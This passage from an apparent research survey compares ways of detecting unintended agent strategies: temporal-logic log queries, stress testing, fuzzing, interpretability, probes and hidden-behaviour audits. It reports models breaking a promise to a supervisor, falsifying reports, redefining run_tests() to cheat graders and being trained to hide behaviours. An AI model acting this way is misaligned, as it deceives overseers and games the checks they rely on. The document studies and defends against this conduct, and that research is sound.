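Writing the formulas also introduces errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions they translated into a formal planning language.

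### What logs can and cannot establish

A log can show what an agent did, and in what order, if neither the agent nor an attacker could write to it. It is weaker evidence that something did not happen. If a system doesn't record deletions, every log satisfies `G ¬deleted`, so an engineer should first delete a test file and confirm that the deletion appears in the log. BenchShield's "inconclusive" verdict is useful because it separates missing evidence from good behaviour.

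A small set of clean logs is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If agents attempt to cheat in 1.3% of runs, the rate found in *OWE-Bench*, 100 random runs have about a 27% chance of containing no attempts.

Engineers can search old logs for a newly discovered exploit only if those logs contain the relevant facts, which is a reason to log more than current queries need.

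## Comparison with behavioural testing

Behavioural testing means running a policy and judging what it does, so checking recorded runs with temporal-logic queries is one form of it. The engineer must choose the situations in which the policy runs and decide how to judge the traces. Temporal logic helps with judging the traces, and most methods that software testers have adapted for trained agents help with choosing the situations, so engineers can often combine the two.

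The simplest way to choose situations is at random, as in training. Random runs give an unbiased estimate of how often something happens, but n runs without it only show that its probability is below about 3/n.

### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how poorly random testing can detect rare failures. They trained simulated humanoids to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes for each. After training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random tester would need about 330,000 episodes (3 × 110,000) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took.

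Their alternative reuses data from training:

1. While the agent trains, record each starting pose, the stage of training and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a second neural network on these records to predict the probability of a fall from a given start.
3. Draw many random starts and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat until it fails.

They also tried this on a simulated racing car, where a failure was a collision with a wall. The median numbers of episodes before the first failure were:

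| Agent | Random starts | Guided starts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |

The guided search took 6 minutes for the humanoid, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so there was no way to tell from the results which of the 36 was safest.

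Guided runs exaggerate the failure rate because the tester picks dangerous starts on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure: if the tester picks a start ten times as often as it would occur naturally, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, whereas random testing needed 510,000.

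The method needs only a yes-or-no result for each run, which a temporal formula could provide. An engineer could therefore use the method to estimate `P=?[F fallen]`, or the probability of a more complicated formula, when the event is too rare to measure with random runs.

Failure prediction is less promising for reward hacking, because the predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent and relies on those versions having failed in related ways. That is plausible for falls, which become rarer with training, but many reward hacks become more common. Box surfing in hide-and-seek, for example, appeared so late in training that earlier records would have contained no examples of it.

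### Likely failures and dangerous moments

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to control the chance events in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft. The algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because a tester can make almost any system fail. For example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment.

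The algorithm's reward includes the logarithm of each event's probability, to favour likely failures. These logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. A failure that needs two events with probability 0.1 each scores ln 0.1 + ln 0.1 ≈ −4.6, which is higher than the −6.9 for a failure that needs one event with probability 0.001.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a failure in these tests as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with the tree search used before.

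A variant of the method compares two systems and searches for events that make one fail but not the other. This could help an engineer who has two policies with the same return. For couriers A and B from the opening example, the search would soon find the shut door, which stops B's delivery but not A's.

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for dangerous moments rather than dangerous events. In the video game Super Mario Bros., a search program played through a level and went back a few steps whenever Mario died. The places where it turned back are called boundary states, and a wrong move there can make death unavoidable. The researchers then put trained agents into these states and let them play for 40 steps. The agent with the largest set of moves died in about 38% of these tests, and the agent that could only run and jump to the right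 died in 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

These percentages aren't death rates in ordinary play, since an agent might rarely get into such situations by itself. But they can be used to check how well average reward predicts safety. Across agents at four stages of training, the correlation between deaths and average reward was −0.7. Agents with higher average reward usually died less often, but reward accounts for only about half of the variation in deaths (0.7² = 0.49).

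### Fuzzing and high-scoring failures

Fuzzing is a standard way to find bugs in software. A program makes small random changes to an input, keeps the promising versions and changes them again. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies this to the starting states of trained policies. It keeps a changed state that lowers the return or leads to a sequence of states unlike those seen before. In 12-hour runs on five models, including driving policies and an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it found an average of 81 to 162 crashes, depending on the model.

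Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In one test environment, it stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They rewrote the tool and gave each method 5,000 tests per environment. Fuzzing found more faults than random testing in six of seven environments. It did no better in the seventh, where a lunar lander failed from about 0.5% of starts. However, a simpler version of the tool, which ignored novelty and kept only starts that lowered the return, always found at least as many faults as the full version.

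Searching for low returns works for crashes because designers usually penalise them. Pang and colleagues write that users can look for other unwanted behaviour, as long as it brings reasonably low rewards. Reward hacking brings high rewards, so a search that favours low returns would lead away from the CoastRunners boat's circling. Replacing the crash test with `G ¬finished` would let the tool detect the circling if it came up, but the search would still favour low returns. To find high-scoring failures, the search needs to be guided by a different measure.

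### A score for how well a run satisfies a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) provides such a number. It is a temporal logic for measurements that change over time, such as speed or distance. Where LTL has yes-or-no labels, STL has comparisons such as `d > 0.5`, and its operators can carry time limits. Every formula also has a robustness score, which gives the margin by which a run satisfies the formula (a positive score) or violates it (a negative score). The score follows a few rules:

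- `x > c` scores x − c, and `x < c` scores c − x.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.
- G takes the lowest score over the steps it covers, and F takes the highest.

Suppose a delivery robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from pedestrians and must get within 1 metre of the doorstep by step 4. If d is the distance to the nearest pedestrian and g the distance to the doorstep, the formula is

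`G(d > 0.5) ∧ F[0,4](g < 1)`

One run gives these values, in metres:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| g | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 − g | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.6 |

The lowest value in the third row is 0.2 and the highest in the fourth is 0.6. The score for the whole formula is the lower of the two, 0.2, so the robot kept to the rules with 20 centimetres to spare.

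Falsification tools search for a run with a negative score. Suppose a tool starts the pedestrian 10 centimetres further to the left and the score drops to 0.1. It then moves the pedestrian further left, and the score becomes −0.1. The robot has now come within 40 centimetres of the pedestrian, which is a counterexample. Plain verdicts would have been "true" for both earlier runs and would not have shown which way to move the pedestrian. As Lee and colleagues explain, tools such as S-TaLiRo lower the score with general optimisation methods, for example simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

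Falsification combines querying and testing by using the same formula to judge each run and to choose the next one. High returns don't steer the search away from violations, because the tool follows the formula's score and ignores the reward. A falsification tool normally looks for the largest violation, even if it is unlikely, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure.

The score helps only if it changes gradually. A label such as `restricted` is either true or false, so an engineer would have to replace it with a measurement, such as the courier's distance from the corridor. If one part of a formula is in metres and another in seconds, the lower of the two scores depends on the choice of units, and the search may concentrate on the wrong part. The search is unnecessary for a strategy that the agent follows in every run, because the first random run already violates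 the formula. Falsification is more useful for strategies that appear only under unusual conditions.

Scores like this can also serve as rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, train agents with a version of LTLf that scores each run between 0 and 1, which gives the agent feedback before it fully satisfies the formula. An agent trained this way might learn to exploit a badly defined label, and the same formula would then give it a high score in testing too. An engineer who trains with a formula therefore needs labels from an independent source to test the agent.

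### Detectors that need no formula

An anomaly detector compares a policy with normal behaviour, so nobody has to describe the failure beforehand. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) proposed a task of this kind, in which a detector is given a trusted policy and must decide whether another policy is aberrant. If courier A were the trusted policy, a detector could flag courier B for choosing a different action at the depot, even if nobody had labelled the corridor. It might also flag a courier that takes a harmless side street, and a person would have to find out what each alarm meant.

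Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them in 15 environments. One detector learns which sequences of three actions are usual and flags runs with many unusual ones, and another flags extreme scores. On 2,156 expert-labelled runs, the combined system found 81.7% of the hacked runs, and 78.4% of the runs it flagged were hacked.

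The result is hard to apply elsewhere because two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, and engineers who can measure the true objective can see the two diverge without an anomaly detector. The paper is also inconsistent about its data. One passage describes the 2,156 runs as free of hacking, which would leave no hacked runs to detect.

If the runs used as normal examples come from an agent that already hacks its reward, the detector learns to treat the hack as normal. A temporal formula doesn't have this problem, because whether a run satisfies it doesn't depend on other runs.

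### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model may behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model acts like one that shares the developers' aims, and queries on ordinary logs cannot distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believe about the grader.

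They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then can't finish its coding task without it. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

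| Version | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar contrast in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

They also used harmless choices between two coding styles. The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and another party prefers the alternative, minus how often it uses the same style when these preferences are swapped. The second party is needed because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing. In one of these tests, the average gap was 33 percentage points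 for an ordinary model and 86 for a version that had learned to hack its rewards.

The promise-breaking rate is an estimate of a satisfaction probability. With labels for the promise and the tool, `P=?[F(promise ∧ F edit)]` is about 0.87 for one copy of the late version and 0.09 for the other. The new information comes from comparing the copies, much as comparing runs with the camera on and off exposed the evasive courier. The researchers had to set the model's belief themselves because a log can record whether a camera was on but not what a model believes.

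The extra training may have changed more than this one belief. Both copies of the early version broke their promise much less often than the original, perhaps because the documents mention honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to the grader, or the documents might have failed to convince it. The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from one training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

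### Requirements, clean results and cost

| Method | Requires | Engineer must describe | A clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | a complete model with probabilities | a formula | the event can't happen in the model |
| Temporal query on random runs | a simulator or logs | a formula | the probability is below about 3/n |
| Guided search, stress testing or fuzzing | a simulator that the tester can control | a test for failure | the search found nothing |
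| STL falsification | a simulator that the tester can control | a formula with measurements | the search found nothing |
| Anomaly detection | examples of normal behaviour | nothing specific | the runs resemble the examples |
| Contrastive beliefs | a model that the tester can retrain | a choice on which the grader and another party disagree | no clear conclusion |

The main obstacle to exact model checking is that it needs all the transition probabilities. None of the behavioural methods needs them all, and adaptive stress testing needs only those for the disturbances. But a tester needs control over the simulator to choose the starting state or the weather, whereas a temporal query can run on old logs.

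**Naming the failure.** Temporal queries and crash tests both require someone to describe the failure beforehand. A crash test can itself be written as the formula `F crash`, and temporal logic improves on it mainly when the order of events matters. Of the methods in the table, only anomaly detection needs no description of the failure, and its alarms are vague as a result.

When a guided search finds no failures, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the tester didn't choose the runs at random. There may still be failures in situations the search didn't cover. To test the search, an engineer can plant a known fault in a copy of the policy and see whether the search finds it. Importance sampling can also estimate the failure probability from guided runs, although the estimate may be too low if the predictor overlooks some kinds of failure.

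Model checking takes more compute as the number of states grows, while the compute needed for testing depends on how long a run takes and how rare the failure is. Checking another formula on existing runs takes very little compute, whereas a guided search usually has to start again for each new kind of failure. The contrastive method requires training modified models, and Højmark and colleagues trained 36 of them for each version of o3 for the coding-style tests alone.

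None of these studies compares temporal queries with a behavioural search on the same policies with the same budget. Mazouni and Gotlieb remark that few studies even compare policy-testing methods with one another. The closest comparison is by Amir and colleagues, who compared an exhaustive verifier with a gradient attack. But the attack used the network's internals, and both methods looked for the same faults, which the researchers had specified.

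A direct comparison would need policies with high returns and known unintended strategies. One group of engineers would write temporal queries, another would use search tools, and neither group would know the strategies beforehand. The researchers could then compare how many strategies each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how much time it spent.

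## Comparison with looking inside the network

Temporal queries and behavioural tests both evaluate a policy by its behaviour. Interpretability research studies what inside the network produces that behaviour. Suppose two couriers always take the road. One courier's network responds to a "no entry" sign on the corridor door, and the other's responds to the door's red paint. In this building the couriers produce the same traces, so every temporal query gives the same answer for both. In a building where the sign hangs on a blue door, only the first courier would stay out. An engineer who could see what each network responds to would know this without testing the couriers in a second building.

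### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the network's output most. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their program blurs a small patch of the screen and records how much this changes the network's scores for the possible actions. The patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes.

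Suppose a Pong network gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 1.0, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.0 and 1.5. The ball's saliency is then ½ × (1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.625. If blurring a piece of background changes only the first score, from 2.0 to 1.9, its saliency is 0.005.

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reason. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's preferred move. Control agents saw random pixels there. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The difference was obvious in the saliency maps, because the agents with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

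The researchers also showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35% to 58%. Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the agents a second time.

A temporal query on ordinary runs would have revealed little here, since both kinds of agent play well. An engineer who suspected the hints could scramble them and rerun a query about winning, but that suspicion comes from the map.

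One of the maps also helped researchers find a fault in a reward. Some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not respond to the ghosts, so the researchers examined the reward and noticed that getting caught by a ghost carried no penalty. These agents played worse than humans, so their scores were already evidence of a problem.

### Explanations that fail when tested

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but a person has to guess why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

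The researchers then tested three explanations by changing the games. One was that a strong Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, since the tunnel it digs through a wall of bricks is highly salient. But when they shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed with its position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, nearby enemies seemed more salient than distant ones. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies didn't reveal one either.

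In the third test, the score displayed on the Amidar screen was often as salient as the player's character. When the researchers altered the displayed number, the agent collected different amounts of reward, typically because it died early. The saliency map had therefore correctly shown that the agent depended on the displayed score, which no designer would want. However, the score's saliency was nearly the same for more and less harmful alterations, so it did not indicate how much they affected behaviour. Running a query such as `P=?[F<=1000 dead]` with the normal display and with an altered one would measure part of that effect directly.

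The same caution applies to one of Greydanus and colleagues' own explanations. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While preparing this shot, the agent responded to little except its own paddle, and didn't respond even to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. That is plausible, but to check it, one would need to make the opponent slightly unpredictable and see whether `P=?[F won]` drops.

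### The coin at the end of the level

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a hidden layer instead of the screen. The agent plays CoinRun, where it must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a randomly generated level. It is rewarded only for collecting the coin. Its network chooses actions and also estimates the agent's chance of success.

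The researchers looked for features, meaning patterns of activity in the hidden layer that respond to one kind of object. They then used attribution, which divides the network's estimate among the features that raise or lower it. Coins mostly raised the estimate, and buzzsaws and enemies mostly lowered it. This helped explain individual failures. In one, a passing enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent jumped into it because the network has no memory.

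Other researchers later put the coin in random places and ran similar agents, as well as Hilton and colleagues' published one. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only if it was in their way. The results above could therefore easily lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the agent was trying to get the coin.

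Hilton and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty, which is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network can divide the credit between them in many ways with much the same result. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network might add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

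A temporal query has the same weakness. The formula `¬coin U end` is true if the agent reaches the end without collecting the coin first. On ordinary levels, its probability is close to 0 both for an agent that goes for the coin and for one that goes for the wall, so the query separates them only after somebody moves the coin.

Feature analysis also works worst on agents that have learned too narrowly. Hilton and colleagues trained some agents on only 100 levels, and these completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Researchers judged that they could interpret between 4% and 53% of these agents' features, depending on the agent and the researcher. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, which completed over 99% of new levels, they could interpret 70% to 96%. These judgements were subjective. Running `P=?[F coin]` on new levels reveals the narrow agents without interpreting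 features.

### Three bridges and one favourite

The bridge-maintenance policy allows a direct comparison, because Gross applied both approaches to the same network. Here the saliency of an input is the size of the gradient, which is how quickly the network's output changes as that input changes. Gross averaged it over the states in which one bridge had a rating of 3 or lower and the other two had ratings of at least 5:

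| Worst bridge | States | Most influential inputs (average gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,151 | bridge 1's rating (2.74), year (1.71), budget (1.49) |
| 2 | 2,636 | bridge 1's rating (1.43), budget (1.16), bridge 2's rating (1.11) |
| 3 | 1,796 | year in the budget cycle (4.03), year (3.06), bridge 1's rating (1.62) |

Even when bridge 2 is the worst, the policy is more sensitive to bridge 1's rating than to bridge 2's. When bridge 3 is the worst, its rating ranks sixth of the seven inputs by sensitivity. The saliency analysis added new information, since none of the queries about failures, poor ratings or the budget had covered how sensitive the policy is to each input.

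Gross calls this a structural bias and a potential gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3, but it may be harmless. If the policy orders major work on bridge 2 at any rating below 4, changing the rating from 2 to 3 makes no difference, so the gradient is small even though the policy responds correctly. The rating of bridge 3 may also matter little because that bridge often gets major work anyway. The policy's most common action, chosen in a third of all states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. The averages also weight all states equally, including those the policy almost never reaches.

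In another test, Gross reduced bridge 1's rating to three coarse levels before passing it to the network. The failure probability fell only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The policy evidently doesn't need a precise rating for bridge 1, but this test doesn't show whether it neglects the other bridges.

A query can check whether the attention comes with neglect. It needs four labels:

- `worst1`: bridge 1 has a rating from 1 to 3 and the others have at least 5.
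- `worst2`: the same for bridge 2.
- `less1`: the agent spends less on bridge 1 than on bridge 2 this year.
- `less2`: the agent spends less on bridge 2 than on bridge 1 this year.

The engineer then compares

- `P=?[F(worst2 ∧ less2)]` / `P=?[F worst2]`
- `P=?[F(worst1 ∧ less1)]` / `P=?[F worst1]`

The first ratio covers runs with bridge 2 in the worst state and gives the share in which the agent still spends more on bridge 1 at least once. If it were much higher than the second ratio, the policy's behaviour would favour bridge 1. A moderate difference could be reasonable if the bridges deteriorate at different speeds.

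These ratios still wouldn't show that bridge 1's rating causes the difference. To test this, the engineer could give the network a fixed rating of 7 for bridge 1 whenever bridge 2 is the worst, rebuild the chain and recompute the first ratio, much as Gross did with the false year. If the ratio stayed the same, bridge 1's rating would not explain the neglect. Gross did not run this kind of query, so we don't know whether the bias affects maintenance.

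### Probes in language models

Researchers often use linear probes on language models. A probe takes the model's activations (the numbers its hidden layers compute), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as honest and cheating answers.

A 2025 experiment compared a probe with other detectors during training. The researchers gave Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, programming problems with a loophole. The grader called `run_tests()`, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The model tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers before training on these problems, and it cheated in about 79% afterward.

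The researchers then trained the model again with a detector in place. They either penalised the answers it flagged or screened them out, so that the model didn't learn from them. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, that ended in widespread cheating:

| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (the real tests) | 0 | 0 |
| Probe | 0 | 1 |
| Language-model judge | 0 | 2 |

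The judge did more damage to the model's programming than the probe, because it flagged many honest answers.

With more accurate detectors, the model generally became better at programming, but accuracy was a poor guide to whether a detector would stop the cheating. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet its penalty stopped the cheating. When the researchers made the ground-truth detector wrong 10% of the time, one of its three penalty runs ended in cheating. The rewards explain why. An answer that passed earned 3.5, while a flagged answer and an honest but incorrect one each earned 0.5. The expected reward for cheating was therefore

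0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure earned. A larger penalty that reduced flagged answers to −0.5 would have brought this down to −0.1. The same calculation applies to a temporal rule used as a penalty. The probe may have done better because it detects something that precedes cheating, as the researchers suggest, or because most of its errors were false alarms.

A simple temporal rule for this loophole would be `G ¬defines_tests`, where `defines_tests` labels any answer that defines the grader's function. Someone has to know about the loophole to write this rule, but the probe had the same limitation, since the researchers had trained it on examples of this loophole and two similar ones.

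*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from a larger dataset of 173,561 programming runs by the model Qwen3-8B. Its monitor combines activations with simple features of the finished files. The monitor scores a run with a shortcut higher than a run without one on the same problem 99.7% of the time. Using it as a penalty reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Most of the runs came from prompts that invited shortcuts, because the model took them in only 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt. The detectors also worked well on runs without such an invitation.

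A query over the action log can detect some of the shortcuts without access to activations. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the runs with shortcuts changed them, so the query `F edits_tests` would catch nearly all of these runs, along with any honest edits. The model cheated in other ways when the tests were read-only, such as writing the expected outputs into its program. No single action in the log identifies that kind of cheating, so a monitor that reads activations is more useful there.

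Reading activations can also give an earlier warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output, although the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

The probes were used to detect a behaviour that was already known, but in an audit the investigator has to discover the behaviour first. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes an early audit from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it with interpretability and prompting tools.

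Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right:

| Investigator's tools | Successful audits |
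|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to write many different inputs, and none of them looked inside the network. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

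The results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator could fail to use a tool's accurate clues because it rarely called the tool, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or couldn't turn them into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same activations. The hidden behaviours in their study were mostly conversational habits, and finding a reward hack that takes several steps may require different tools.

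### From an internal clue to a query

Internal analysis can suggest what to ask, and a query can measure how often it happens. An engineer could combine them in four steps:

1. Find an input or feature with an unexpected influence on the network.
2. Turn this into a claim about behaviour, and write the labels for it.
3. Run the query on ordinary behaviour.
4. Change the suspected cause and run the query again.

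The best evidence for combining the two methods comes from CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues had found a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. If they were right, an agent without it should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. They edited the network to remove the feature and tested the edited agent on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws, an estimate of `P=?[F hit_buzzsaw]`, rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The experiment confirmed what the feature does but didn't uncover an unintended strategy.

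On paper, the sepsis study comes closer to the procedure, because Gross turned an internal finding, the importance of the previous fluid dose, into a label and queried it. But the label describes the network's inputs, not the treatment, and nearly all states have it, so the query's answer was almost inevitable. If the policy continues the last dose, a better query would use a label `repeat` for states where the policy keeps the fluid level unchanged. `P=?[repeat U ended]` would then give the probability that the level never changes before the run ends. Comparing that probability with those of other policies that achieve the same survival would show whether the behavior is unusual.

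A probe's output can also be a label. Let `signal` mean that a probe has flagged the model's activations, and let `visible` mean that cheating has appeared in the output. The formula `¬visible U (signal ∧ ¬visible)` is true of runs in which the internal signal comes first. An engineer could compute the share of cheating runs that satisfy this formula and compare it with the share of honest runs that satisfy `F signal`. The comparison matters because a probe that flags everything would also flag every cheat in advance.

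Internal analysis can also come after behaviour has revealed a problem, as it did with the moved coin. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the network's estimate of success rose far more as the agent approached the final wall than when it saw the coin. This helps explain the behaviour, but one run is weak evidence.

None of these studies carried out all four steps on a high-scoring policy and confirmed an unintended strategy that nobody had known about. The false-year test in the bridge study produced evidence of reward hacking, but it measured failures, not how the policy treats bridges late in ordinary runs. No study confirmed the suspected effect of the bias towards bridge 1 or the suspected danger of the sepsis policy's reliance on the previous dose. The behaviours in the language-model studies were planted, elicited by prompts or made possible by a known loophole.
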